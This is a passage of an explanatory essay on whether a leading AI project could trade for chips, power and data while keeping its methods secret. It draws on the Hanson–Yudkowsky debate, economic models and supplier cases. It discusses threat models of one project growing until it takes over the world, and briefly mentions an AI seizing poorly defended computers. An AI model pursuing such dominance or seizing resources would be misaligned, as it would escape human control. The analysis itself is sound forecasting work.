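# Selective Secrecy: Can a Leading AI Project Trade with the World and Keep Its Lead?

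## What is the dispute about isolated projects and trade?

Selective secrecy means trading with the outside world while keeping secret the few methods that give a project its lead over competitors. A company practises it when it buys machines, power and labour on the open market and sells a product, but tells nobody how it makes that product. Some writers fear that a single artificial intelligence (AI) project could improve its own systems so quickly that it outgrew everyone else put together. Critics object that nobody grows like that alone, since progress in each part of a modern economy depends on progress in the others. Selective secrecy is a reply to this objection, because the project could buy what it needs from others and still keep its best ideas to itself.

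The dispute began with autarky, which means producing everything one needs without trading with outsiders. A reader later brought up selective secrecy in a comment thread.

### Hanson's case against isolation

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), the economist Robin Hanson accused his fellow futurists of a shared bias toward imagining parts of the future economy that would need very little from the rest of it. His examples include space colonies, private legal systems, and the "genie" factory, a machine that would turn a few raw chemicals into any consumer good, including more factories. He suspected that this habit evolved because human minds took shape in small tribes that met most of their own needs, and that people still picture their future home as such a tribe.

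Hanson countered this with the division of labour. Towns specialised, then regions, then countries, and firms now ship parts around the world because the gains from specialisation exceed the high cost of transport. Specialists who work close together also get better at improving their specialty, and other people use those improvements in their own work. Hanson gave the example of computer chips, which keep getting harder to design as they shrink. A richer world can spend more on the problem, so chip designers benefit from growth in unrelated industries. In earlier times, when regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

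Hanson thinks it quite possible that economic growth will speed up further. He notes that the world economy doubled about every fifteen years over the last century, compared with roughly every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming. But he doubts there will be a "local singularity", in which one small group makes sudden advances and grows until it can take over everything. He argues that this would require a technology that meets two conditions. A small group must be able to keep producing advances in it at will, without waiting for advances elsewhere, and great progress in that technology alone must be enough to take over the world. He knew of no such technology.

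He applies this reasoning to the genie factory, where a breakthrough in one area would be limited by the areas without one. When he wrote, manufacturing made up about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in manufacturing about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly lower the cost of only that 5%. Lowering the rest would require automating everything else a factory does, including quality control, waste handling and error recovery, and fitting it all into one machine.

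Hanson accepts that autarky is physically possible but questions whether anyone would choose it, given its drawbacks. He argues that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and those that trade are still far ahead.

The essay gives no measurements for that last claim and makes the point about isolated regions in one sentence. It also doesn't distinguish dependence on other people's goods from dependence on their discoveries. A project that trades clearly gets the goods, but it gets the discoveries only if others publish them, sell them, or build them into their products.

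### Yudkowsky's factory that needs nobody

Hanson posted excerpts from *Dreams of Autarky* on 27 November 2008, during a long blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly, or "go foom". On the same day Yudkowsky posted "Total Nano Domination", which describes how a project might stop needing the outside world. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

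Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson about the present. His example is Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team built the mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s and hoped to use better tools to make still better tools. Somebody in Engelbart's position has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. This ties his fortunes to theirs, and it also puts a limit on compounding: however good his private tools become, they do nothing to improve the chips or cheapen the power, because other people make those. Gains compound only through the work a project does itself. (Yudkowsky did not think Engelbart would have run away with the world even with his own chip plant and power station. In his notation, borrowed from reactor physics, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, and he doubted that computer tools of that kind could keep k above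 1.)

Molecular nanotechnology would let a project leave the global economy and keep compounding its growth on its own. A factory that builds things atom by atom can make its spare parts from atoms available anywhere, and if it can build solar cells, it can supply its own energy too. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining two things sent back to 1950. Someone who received a modern computer probably could not conquer anything with it, because the computing industry depends on chip factories that did not exist then. Someone who received a nanofactory with a library of designs might succeed, because the factory contains its own supply chain.

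Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual ascent in which no single actor ever gets a sudden advantage, mainly because design and debugging stay hard after manufacturing becomes easy. Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine may make 25%, 90% or even 99% of itself and still need an expensive chip from somebody else. If many countries are racing, the others will be part of the way there when one finishes, and they will still have their missiles. Even a group that got replicators a week early, and could spread them over the Earth in days, would have to design weapons or some other means of governing before it ruled anything.

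The harder case in the post adds uploads, which are software copies of human minds. Yudkowsky supposes that nanotechnology already exists and one state gets working upload researchers a day before the others. At ten thousand times human speed, the uploads do about a year of work in an hour, and they spend some of that time making themselves faster. At a hundred thousand times, they do ten years of work in the next hour. The leading state could publish its methods and let everyone catch up, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick of its own. Because the project now supplies its own researchers as well as its own materials, a small advantage can grow very large before anyone copies it. Yudkowsky says he does not believe in this scenario, but uses it to illustrate that races between projects tend to become less stable as projects produce more of their own inputs.

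Yudkowsky grants in the post that groups may trade so much that most of the research any one of them uses comes from outside it, and that one group's 50% advantage would then not cascade very far. Hanson would presumably say that this is how the world works. They agree that the share of a project's progress that comes from outside is what matters, but disagree about how low that share can go.

In the comments under his own post, Hanson questioned the weakest step in the argument, from automation to self-sufficiency. Production could become almost fully automatic without becoming local, he wrote, if each group automated one stage and shipped its output to the next. Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own processors rather than sending them to distant specialised ones, even though sending information costs next to nothing. This no longer holds for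 AI developers, who routinely rent specialised processors in distant data centres. At the time, Hanson replied only that both arrangements suited current circumstances and that nobody knew which one future circumstances would favour.

### The Google reply

Under each of the two posts, a reader objected to how the problem had been set up. The reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post asked why a project would not use the outside world's resources, and worried about a firm like Google, which takes from everyone else but does not share everything it builds. The firm's private tools accumulate and help it produce more tools, and outsiders have no access to them. A firm that does this faster than its competitors, across enough fields, keeps extending its lead, at least until the competition authorities notice. The reader commenting on Hanson's post quoted his sentence about isolated and non-isolated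 groups and made the same point, adding that the firm gives up only the money it could have made in the short run by selling its private technology, and can absorb that loss a little at a time.

The second comment mentions the first, so one person wrote both. That person was probably Tim Tyler, judging only by the comments' resemblance to an undated essay in which he makes the same case and argues that companies are already self-improving systems. Tyler names Google, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, as organisations with large amounts of software that they don't share. He acknowledges the cost of secrecy more openly than the comments do, saying that these organisations might earn more by sharing with partners. He also gives a reason for staying connected that neither debater had raised. A company can hire people for whatever machines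 still do badly and replace them task by task, while an all-machine project would have to work without human labour from the start.

Hanson seems not to have answered the Google point. His comments under the two posts, as printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, are about local production and automation. But the book is a selection, so he may have replied elsewhere.

The reply has a point. Hanson compares small isolated groups with small groups that trade, and a secretive firm with suppliers and customers is one of those that trade, so his arguments for trade all favour that firm. But the comments assume without argument the two claims that most need support: that the firm improves faster than its competitors, and that lost sales are the only disadvantage of secrecy.

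Each debater had identified a different way that secrecy handicaps a project. Two weeks earlier, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool, which is very nearly the firm in the Google reply. It would develop a set of tools that improved one another, sell a few minor patents along the way, and keep its main improvements secret until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson objected that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually build up across a large community of toolmakers and users, and a firm that hides its tools shuts that community out. As evidence he cited Engelbart, whose team had astonishingly good ideas early but displaced almost nobody. Engelbart's case doesn't test secrecy well, however, because he showed his system to a thousand computer professionals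 in 1968 and lost most of his funding a few years later. His team neither hid its methods nor had the money to keep building on them.

Yudkowsky's handicap arises when a firm depends on a chipmaker such as Intel. Suppose UberTool buys its chips and discovers a much better way to design them. It must either give the chipmaker the method, which leaks the secret, or keep using worse chips than it knows how to design. UberTool could avoid both by building its own chip plant, but that would be enormously expensive and would move the firm back toward autarky.

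### Why ideas can stay behind when goods move

Selective secrecy is possible because goods, unlike ideas, are what economists call rival, meaning that one person's use of them prevents another's. While one buyer runs a calculation on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. A method for getting more out of chips is non-rival, because everyone who knows it can use it at once without leaving less for the others. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a comment during the debate. He wrote that several actors can use one good design unless patents stop them, while an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

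Non-rivalry also holds inside the firm, which makes buying inputs more attractive to a project with a secret. A method that gets a fifth more work out of every chip is worth 200 extra chips to a project with 1,000 chips and 20,000 to a project with 100,000, but it costs no more to use at the larger scale. A project in autarky can apply its secret only to the chips it can make, while one that trades can apply it to as many as it can buy, without its suppliers needing to know that the secret exists.

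A non-rival idea can still be exclusive for as long as its owner can keep others from learning it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. An owner can therefore use the Act to sue a thief or an employee who breaks a confidence, but not a rival who buys the product honestly and works out how it was made. A patent instead requires the inventor to publish the method in exchange for a time-limited right to stop others from using it.

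Courts can also order a thief to return a stolen machine. They can bar a rival from using a stolen method, but the rival's engineers will still know how it works.

### Five postures

Some ways of "trading while keeping secrets" expose a project much more than others. It helps to separate them by what the project buys and what it lets out.

| Posture | What comes in | What goes out | What a rival can study |
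|---|---|---|---|
| Full autarky | Nothing | Nothing | Only what spies or defectors bring out |
| Buying inputs and selling nothing | Chips, energy, labour, services | Money | The project's orders, its suppliers and its former staff |
| Selling outputs while hiding the method | The same inputs | Finished goods or results | The products as well |
| Selling access to the capability | The same inputs | Use of the system itself, for a fee | The system's behaviour on inputs the rival chooses |
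| Publishing | The same inputs, plus outsiders' improvements | The method | The method |

Selective secrecy covers the three middle rows. Yudkowsky's nanofactory is in the top row. UberTool is in the second row because it buys its hardware and electricity from others and sells nothing except a few minor patents. Google in 2008 mostly sold outputs. The public saw search results and advertisers bought space beside them, but Google kept its ranking software in-house.

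Selling access to an AI system shows far more of what it can do than selling its outputs, though the two can look similar. For example, a project whose system designs excellent batteries could make and sell them, and a rival could take one apart and learn about that battery. If the project instead charges other firms to put their own design problems to the system, the customers pick the problems, can submit thousands of them, and may well be competitors. Access probably brings in more money, because customers find uses that the project would never have thought of. A project doesn't have to treat all its systems the same way. It may sell access to last year's system and keep this year's for its own research.

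Whether any of the three middle postures works depends on two things. The first is how much the project can regain through trade. It can buy most of the goods that an isolated group would lack, and it gets some of the outside progress too, since each new generation of chips incorporates the chipmaker's discoveries. But it still loses the small improvements that outsiders would have made to the hidden method had they known it. How much this loss matters depends on whether the lead came from a few large insights or, as Hanson believed, from thousands of small ones.

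The other question is how much the same trade helps rivals. In mid-November 2008, Hanson had listed two relevant mechanisms among the factors that determine how far an industry's best firm gets ahead of the rest. When firms need inputs from one another, a winner's suppliers share in its gains, and when information about a firm's work leaks, others copy the best. Both narrow the gap. He thought that leaks had become much easier over history, and that this explained why many competitors survived the rise of farming and industry when apparently none had survived the rise of the first form of life on Earth. The Google reply holds only if leaks are slower than the leader's own progress, a condition that the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson later examined in more detail.

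## How much of the cost of isolation does buying inputs avoid?

Two parties can trade without either learning how the other works. The buyer needs to know what the product does and what it costs, and the seller needs to know that the buyer will pay. A small example with invented numbers illustrates how much a secretive project could gain from such trade.

### Trading without telling

Suppose an economy produces only chips and units of software service, and everyone wants them in equal numbers because each is useless without the other. A leading project has 100 hours of labour. It needs 10 hours to make a chip but, thanks to a secret method, only 1 hour to make a unit of service. The rest of the world has 1,000 hours of labour and needs 2 hours to make a chip and 10 to make a unit of service.

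Without trade, the leader spends 11 hours on each pair of one chip and one service, so it ends up with 9.1 pairs. The world spends 12 hours on each pair and ends up with 83.3.

Now suppose they trade, and a service sells for 5 chips. The leader stops making chips and spends all 100 hours on services. It sells 16.7 of them for 83.3 chips and keeps 83.3, which gives it 83.3 pairs, about nine times what it had alone. The world gains nothing, because the 5 chips it trades for each service take ten hours to make, as long as it would need to produce the service itself. If a service sells for 2 chips instead, the leader sells 33.3 services and has 66.7 pairs. The world gets a ten-hour service for four hours of work, and has 100 pairs.

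| | Leader's pairs | World's pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 9.1 | 83.3 | 92.4 |
| A service sells for 5 chips | 83.3 | 83.3 | 166.7 |
| A service sells for 2 chips | 66.7 | 100 | 166.7 |
| A service sells for a tenth of a chip | 9.1 | 157.6 | 166.7 |

The total number of pairs is the same at every price. Specialisation creates the extra 74.2 pairs, and the price only affects how the leader and the world divide them. The price of a service can't rise above 5 chips, because the world would then make its own services, or fall below a tenth of a chip, because the leader could make that much of a chip itself in the hour it spends on a service.

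The leader never has to explain its method. Its customers know that a service costs them 5 chips, but they can't tell whether it took the leader one hour or nine. An attentive supplier might learn something from the leader's orders, but the gains from trade don't depend on the supplier learning anything.

### Who sets the price

A leader that is the only seller can charge just under 5 chips and keep nearly all of the gain. Adding a second seller with the same method and 100 hours would not lower the price. At 5 chips, the world wants 83.3 services, and the two sellers together would supply only 33.3. The world would still make the other 50 itself, at ten hours each, so it would still pay nearly 5 chips for one more. Competition lowers the price only when the sellers can supply the whole market, which in this example takes more than 500 hours in total.

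Suppose, then, that the people who know the method have 600 hours between them. If they all belong to one firm, it can hold the price just under 5 chips and sell the world only what it wants at that price. The firm ends up with about 426 pairs and the world with 83. If they belong to six competing firms, some firms will have services left over, and they will undercut one another until a service sells for a tenth of a chip. The six firms together then have about 55 pairs, and the world has about 455. (The price falls this suddenly because nobody in the example has any use for a service without a chip. With more flexible customers it would fall gradually.)

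So a leader has reason to guard its method even if nobody is close to overtaking it, because once enough others know the method, most of the gains from trade go to the customers. Hanson points out that a winner's suppliers share in its gains, but in the example the size of their share depends on the price. The leader can set that price only because many competing sellers offer chips. If a single company made all the chips, it and the leader would have to bargain, and the price could end up anywhere in the range.

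### What an improvement is worth

Trade also makes the leader's improvements more valuable. Suppose the leader halves the time it needs to produce a service, from an hour to half an hour. In isolation, this raises its output only from 9.1 pairs to 9.5, because ten of the eleven hours spent on each pair went into the chip. Hanson's genie factory had the same problem. But if the leader can sell services for 5 chips each, the same improvement doubles its output from 83.3 pairs to 166.7, because it can exchange the additional services for chips.

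Trade raises the maximum number of pairs a leader can have from 10 to about 427. An isolated leader can make only 10 chips in 100 hours, so it can't get past 10 pairs however good its services become. A leader that trades reaches its limit when it supplies all of the world's services and takes most of the world's chips. Further improvements to its services then gain it nothing, and it can have more pairs only if the chipmakers, who don't know its method, produce more chips.

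The example uses invented numbers, so it can't show how large the gains would be for a real project. It also leaves out a second project racing the first, customers who refuse to deal with the leader, and any progress by the chipmakers.

### Ideas can flow one way

The example doesn't include a flow of ideas either, and ideas may be worth more than goods. *Trade, Diffusion and the Gains from Openness* (Rodríguez-Clare 2007) estimates what countries gain from each. In its model, people in every country come up with ideas at a constant rate. Each idea is a way of making one good, its quality is random, and producers use the best idea they have access to. A country with few researchers gets few ideas, and therefore few excellent ones. It can benefit from a better foreign idea, such as Japan's way of making cars, by importing the product or by learning the method and making the product at home.

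Rodríguez-Clare chose the model's parameters to match the observed trade between rich countries and their observed growth. In the model, trade and the spread of ideas together raised the income of a country that does 1% of the world's research by 206–240% compared with complete isolation. If the country was already receiving foreign ideas, opening up to trade raised its income by only 13–24%. A ban on trade would therefore cost such a country roughly 12–19% of its income, while a ban on both trade and foreign ideas would cost about 70%. These figures assume no transport costs. When he included them, Finland, which does about 1% of the research in the model, gained 174% from trade and foreign ideas together and 9% from trade.

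Goods and ideas can partly replace each other, so their contributions are hard to separate. A country that can't import a product has more reason to learn how to make it. In an earlier model in which ideas did not spread at all, the gain from trade was 41%. Rodríguez-Clare also counts the research built into imported goods as a gain from trade, and he assumes that ideas take somewhere between 40 and 100 years on average to pass from one rich country to another. That is far slower than anything published online spreads today. If ideas spread faster, the total gain is larger and the part due to trade is smaller. Buera and Oberfield also doubt that trade alone accounts for most of the gains from openness. They point out that the gains in standard trade models are too small to explain growth like South Korea's after the war or China's more recently.

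The 13–24% can't be applied to a company, because a company makes a much narrower range of things than Finland does and would suffer far more if it couldn't buy anything. The worked example leaves out that a project can keep its own ideas secret and still receive other people's. If ideas matter as much as Rodríguez-Clare's estimates suggest, this makes selective secrecy look considerably better than autarky.

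Much of this inflow is what economists call knowledge spillovers, meaning knowledge that people get without paying its producer the full value. The project's researchers can read journals and use open-source software. The project can also hire experts whose training somebody else paid for, and it benefits from the chipmaker's research when it buys chips. It pays for some of this, but it doesn't have to publish anything in return.

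In Rodríguez-Clare's model no country takes ideas while withholding its own. But the gain from diffusion comes from receiving ideas, and a country with 1% of the world's research that stopped sharing could still receive ideas from the other 99%. The weakness of the model for this purpose is that new ideas don't build on old ones. A country that hid its methods would never miss the improvements that foreigners might have made to them, and this was the loss that Hanson emphasised. (Rodríguez-Clare reports very similar results from an earlier version in which knowledge spillovers made new ideas arrive faster.)

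The two flows are harder to separate in another model, from *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*. In it, people get new ideas from those they do business or compete with, so trade raises productivity by putting producers in contact with more efficient ones. A project that buys from the world's best suppliers would learn from them, but they could also learn from the project.

The one-way flow also depends on everyone else staying open, which the leader can't count on. One secretive project barely reduces the amount of published research, but if its competitors adopt the same policy, they all lose access to each other's work. *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth Revisited* models an extreme version of this problem with two identical countries. Trade in goods alone reduced their long-run growth, while trade in both goods and ideas increased it. An AI project could still learn from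 universities and many other firms, so the harm should be smaller.

### What secrecy still costs

Hanson's main objection to his imaginary company UberTool was that outsiders can't improve tools they have never seen. This is less clearly a loss for a project that cares about its lead. Publishing a method might improve it but still shorten the lead, because competitors could use the method and every improvement to it.

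The greater danger is a rival method that thousands of people are improving in public. The leader can add their improvements to its own, but only if they fit its method. Software companies that keep a private version of an open-source program run into this problem. At first they can copy in each public improvement with little effort. As the two versions grow apart, each improvement takes more work to adapt, and eventually the companies may find it easier to do without them.

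Secrecy also prevents suppliers from tailoring their parts. The safest purchases for a secretive project are commodity inputs, meaning goods and services that many sellers offer on similar terms to any buyer. These are designed for the average customer, whose needs may be very different from the project's. Suppose, in the worked example, that a chip designed around the secret method could do the work of two ordinary chips. At 5 chips per service, a leader with such chips could run 90.9 units of service instead of 83.3. By keeping its method from the chipmaker, the leader gives up about 8% of the output it could have had, which it might well accept. But a leader that has reached the limit, with more services than it can find chips for, would double its output with the custom chips. The loss from secrecy therefore grows as the method improves.

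The other costs arise inside the project. Julia Liebeskind (1997), in *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, examined three ways firms can protect what they know: rules, pay schemes, and structural isolation, which keeps people or units apart. She concluded that keeping secrets by these means is "both difficult and costly", and that firms can be expected to consider the cost when deciding how to organise themselves.

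In an earlier paper (1996), Liebeskind argued that firms can nevertheless protect knowledge better than market contracts can. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research unit, summarises the methods that her two papers describe. A firm can give key employees shares, or delay their promotions, stock options and pensions so that they lose money by leaving. Employment contracts can include confidentiality clauses and bans on working for a competitor. A firm can also decide which parts of the building employees may enter and which colleagues they may talk to. It has much less control over a supplier's employees.

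By Liebeskind's argument, a secretive project has a reason to do sensitive work itself even when an outside specialist would do it better. Such a project would buy its electricity and standard chips but might design its most unusual equipment in-house. It would give up some of the gains from specialisation with each task it does itself instead of outsourcing.

Protecting secrets with shares and delayed pay costs money, and employees who can't easily take their reputation elsewhere may ask for higher pay. Isolation wastes work, because two teams that aren't allowed to talk may solve the same problem twice, or one may spend months on an approach the other has already found useless.

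The HP Labs study interviewed five members of staff at one site, including the director. The staff talked about delays caused by restrictions on communication more often than about worse decisions or less creativity, which the interviewers had expected to hear about. In one software project, the lab put identifying tags into each copy of the source code so that it could trace any leak to the person responsible. Several interviewees thought this worked, but it delayed distribution of the code, and the project took longer to finish. In another case, a partner's country required encrypted messages while HP's auditing rules favoured plain text, and the mismatch caused delays and extra work.

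Delay is a problem for a project in a race. The researchers note that secrecy and being first are two of the main ways firms profit from research, and that the HP interviews suggest the two conflict. If security rules delay a project with a six-month lead by a month, it loses a sixth of that lead even if nothing leaks. Five interviews are weak evidence, however. HP Labs also shared most of its technical work freely inside the lab and guarded its clients' information more closely, so the interviews reveal little about how much a lab would lose by dividing up its core research.

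A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping its secrets from outsiders but not from its own staff. The HP Labs study quotes two former Google executives, who wrote that the company shared virtually everything with its employees by default, including information on almost every upcoming product. Apple, by contrast, split big projects among small teams and told employees not to fraternise with other groups, according to a 2008 *New York Times* report also quoted in the study. Both companies became enormously successful, so neither policy is ruinous. Google's policy avoids more duplicated work, but it also lets any one employee leave with more secrets. On morale, Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024) write that keeping an employer's secrets can make people feel isolated and stressed, but can also give them a sense of status and purpose.

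### How much of Hanson's argument survives

Hanson believed that one group could take over everything only if progress in its key technology depended on nothing outside the group. If selective secrecy works, this condition is too strict, because a leader can depend on others and still pull ahead of them, provided that they keep selling to it and can't match its method. The leader in the worked example depends on others for nearly all its chips, but at its limit it still has about 427 of the economy's 510 pairs, five times as many as everyone else combined.

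His argument is stronger as a claim about speed. Once the leader reaches the limit, it can't grow faster than the supply of chips. If the chipmakers double their output, the leader's output roughly doubles too. But the leader has to wait for them unless it accepts one of the drawbacks UberTool faced, by either telling them what it knows or building its own chip plant.

Hanson's argument about ideas still holds, in a narrower form. A secretive project still receives the world's discoveries, as long as others keep publishing and selling them, but it gets no outside help with its own method and loses time to its precautions. Neither loss has to be fatal to a project that is well ahead, but both last as long as the secrecy does. Together they could erase the whole advantage of a project that improves only slightly faster than its competitors.

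## What do suppliers learn, and what reaches rivals through them?

In the worked example, the chipmakers only had to know how many chips a unit of service required. Real suppliers usually find out more, because customers ask for particular features, send engineers to discuss them, and complain when something doesn't work. Many suppliers also sell to the customer's rivals.

Buying an input can help rivals in four ways. The specification of an order may reveal part of the buyer's design. If the buyer and the supplier design a part together, the supplier's engineers also learn why the buyer wants it. A supplier that uses the buyer's money to improve its product can sell the improved product to everyone. And a supplier with few competitors can raise its price, ration supply, or refuse to sell. Only the first two ways require the supplier's knowledge to leak.

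### What an order gives away

Suppose an AI developer discovers that it can train its models with much less precise arithmetic than anyone else uses. The seller learns roughly how big the developer's budget is if it orders ten thousand standard chips, but learns much of the discovery if it orders chips that do only low-precision arithmetic. A rival that hears about the low-precision order still doesn't know how the developer made the method work, but it knows which of its own ideas to try next.

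A customer can leave the reasons for each feature out of a written specification, but joint design usually reveals them. When a chip turns out too hot or too expensive, the supplier's engineers have to help decide which features to drop, so they need to know what each one does for the customer. They also learn what the customer tried and abandoned. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from handing over documents, but it is much harder to stop them from using their improved judgement when they advise the next customer.

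Suppliers have a strong reason to keep their customers' secrets, since one known for leaking would lose its best customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many competing designers, sells no chips of its own design, which makes it easier for those designers to trust it.

### How rivals gain without a leak

Suppose a leader's secret method gets 120 units of work from a chip that gives its rivals 100. The leader pays the chipmaker to develop a chip that is twice as fast, and the chipmaker sells it to everyone. The leader now gets 240 units from each chip and its rivals get 200. The leader is still 20% ahead, but it has paid to develop an improvement that its rivals got just by buying the chip.

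The same 20% lead may also amount to less time when everyone improves faster. If the leader and its rivals all improve by 20% a year, the rivals are a year behind. If better chips raise everyone's rate to 40%, the rivals are only about six and a half months behind.

The leader does worse if the new chip makes its secret unnecessary. For example, the secret might be a way of working around slow memory, and the new chip might have fast memory. Everyone then gets 200 units, and the leader has paid to remove its own advantage. It could ask for a period of exclusive use, but the chipmaker would want compensation for the lost sales.

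Scarcity can also remove a lead without any leak. Suppose the leader's method gets a fifth more work out of each chip, and the leader wants 100,000 chips but the only supplier will sell it just 60,000. Those chips do as much work for the leader as 72,000 would for a rival, so a rival with 75,000 chips and no secret is ahead. The supplier may prefer this outcome, because a single surviving customer could bargain down the supplier's prices. But a rich leader can use scarcity against its rivals by reserving the supply before they do.

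### What happened to suppliers in Lithuania

In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?* (2004), the economist Beata Javorcik looked for evidence that firms become more productive by supplying foreign-owned companies. She expected multinationals to guard their knowledge from competitors but share some of it with suppliers, since better suppliers would benefit them. In one example she was given, a Czech maker of aluminium castings signed its first contract with a multinational, whose staff then visited for two days a month to improve its quality control. The Czech firm went on to make the same improvements on production lines that served other customers.

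Javorcik used annual survey data on Lithuanian manufacturers from 1996 to 2000, covering about 1,900 to 2,700 firms a year. For each industry, she calculated the share of output sold to other industries, weighted by how much of each buying industry's output came from foreign-owned firms. For example, if the sugar industry sells half its output to jam makers and half to chocolate makers, and foreign companies make half the chocolate but none of the jam, the measure is 25%. She then compared changes in this measure with changes in the productivity of domestic firms, allowing for changes in demand and industry concentration.

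When the measure rose by 4 percentage points, domestic firms in the supplying industry produced about 15% more from the same inputs. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but her estimates based on two-year and four-year changes are larger and more precise. *When Does FDI Have Positive Spillovers* (Gorodnichenko, Svejnar and Terrell, 2014) also found that selling to foreign companies had a consistently positive effect on productivity, using data from 17 countries between 2002 and 2005.

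This supports the idea that suppliers learn from demanding customers, but Javorcik could not observe the learning directly. Her data don't identify which firms sold to multinationals, so she inferred contact from a 1996 table of trade between industries. She also couldn't separate what customers taught their suppliers from what suppliers worked out themselves to meet customers' demands for better quality and punctual delivery. The difference matters for a secretive project because a strict customer that explains nothing could still leave its suppliers better able to serve the customer's rivals.

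The study also roughly tests whether rivals benefit. If improved suppliers passed large gains on to all their customers, domestic firms in the same industry as the multinationals should have become more productive too. Javorcik found no robust evidence of this. Gains appeared only in the four-year comparisons, which had few observations. But the multinationals may also have taken sales from these firms, which would make the firms look less productive and hide any benefit. The Lithuanian evidence is therefore much stronger on what suppliers gain than on what rivals gain through them.

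The gains to suppliers came from industries with partly foreign-owned customers. Javorcik found no significant effect from wholly foreign-owned customers, and attributes the difference to how much each type of company buys locally. In a survey in neighbouring Latvia, over half of the partly foreign-owned companies bought their inputs locally, compared with 9% of the wholly foreign-owned ones. Her data also can't rule out that local partners carried knowledge out of the companies. If her explanation is right, a company can teach outsiders less by buying less from them, but it gives up some of the gains from trade.

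### Which AI inputs are commodities?

A commodity input has many sellers, so no single one can dictate terms to a secretive project. It is also a standard product, so an order reveals little. Some of the inputs that AI developers need in late 2026 have only one of these features.

| Input | Choice of sellers | What an order reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Usually adequate, but large new connections can take years | The size and location of the data centre |
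| Standard cloud capacity | Several large providers | How much computing the project uses, and when |
| Leading-edge chips | Very few | Mainly the quantity |
| Custom accelerators | Very few | Which calculations the project wants to speed up |
| Expert-written training data | Many | Which skills the project wants its models to gain |

Electricity and standard cloud capacity are the closest to commodities, but some cloud providers also develop AI models. A project that rents from Google, for instance, reveals to a competitor how fast its computing needs are growing.

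Leading-edge chips are standard products in that Nvidia sells the same models to competing developers, so a developer can buy them without giving away its method. But it can't easily go elsewhere if the seller raises the price or runs out, because there are few alternatives, and even fewer further up the supply chain. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print them.

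Custom accelerators, chips designed for one developer's AI work, lack both protections. Broadcom has worked with Google on its accelerators for years, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was developing its own with Broadcom. Broadcom therefore now has reason to know what two leading rivals want from their chips. This doesn't mean that either company's ideas have reached the other, and Broadcom would have a lot to lose if they did.

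Many suppliers sell training data written by experts, but orders for it may reveal more about a developer's research plans than anything else on the list. If a developer suddenly orders thousands of worked problems in organic chemistry, its supplier learns what it is working on and probably what its current model does badly.

### When a rival buys into a supplier

Scale AI pays contractors to write and label training data, and for several years it served many of the leading developers at once. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's AI.

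Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million that year. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google now planned to leave, Microsoft was pulling back, and xAI wanted to leave. Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products, and they worried that Meta would learn their research priorities and technical plans.

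OpenAI's withdrawal is weaker evidence of this fear. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI had started to reduce its work with Scale before Meta bought the stake, and that it wanted more specialised data than Scale could provide. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, but Reuters' sources said it decided to move all its main contracts because of the Meta deal.

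Neither article reports that Meta obtained a customer's secrets. But developers considered the risk serious enough to change suppliers, and they could do so quickly, with competing data firms ready to take the work. Some of the strongest statements about the need for neutral suppliers came from the heads of those firms, who stood to gain. When a customer leaves, though, the supplier's staff still know what they learned from it, and the customer has to tell the next supplier what it wants. The head of Mercor, another data company, told Reuters that many AI labs now wanted to hire data labellers in-house to keep their data secure. That fits Liebeskind's argument for doing sensitive work inside the firm, though Mercor also sells recruiting services to labs that want to do this.

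Two other cases from the same summer come closer to a leak. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects, some marked confidential, in online documents that anyone with the link could open. A competitor could have read them, though that doesn't mean one did. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which sells equipment to TSMC, and the prosecutors alleged that he wanted the information to help his new employer win orders.

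The TSMC case is about secrets reaching a supplier, and the charges did not depend on their reaching another chipmaker. But it illustrates why a supplier might want a customer's secrets even if it doesn't intend to sell them. The supplier could use them to make its own product fit the customer's process, and might then offer the better product to others. Public cases can't show how common such leaks are, since a supplier or rival that isn't caught has no reason to disclose them.

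### Splitting the design

A buyer can limit what each supplier learns by dividing the design so that no supplier sees the whole, as Henry Bessemer did when he ordered the parts of his machines from different firms. *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2015) gives an earlier example. In the eighteenth century, the Elector of Saxony protected his monopoly on European porcelain by imprisoning its inventor in a fortress at Meissen. When the inventor was near death, the Elector ordered him to teach one successor how to make the porcelain paste and another how to make the glaze.

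Baldwin and Henkel's model shows why this can work. A firm has to share its secret with *N* people, who may be employees or suppliers. Each is trustworthy with probability *t*, and the others will set up a competitor if it pays. The firm's business is worth *V* without a competitor and a fraction *α* of that with one. If it simply trusts everyone, the firm can expect

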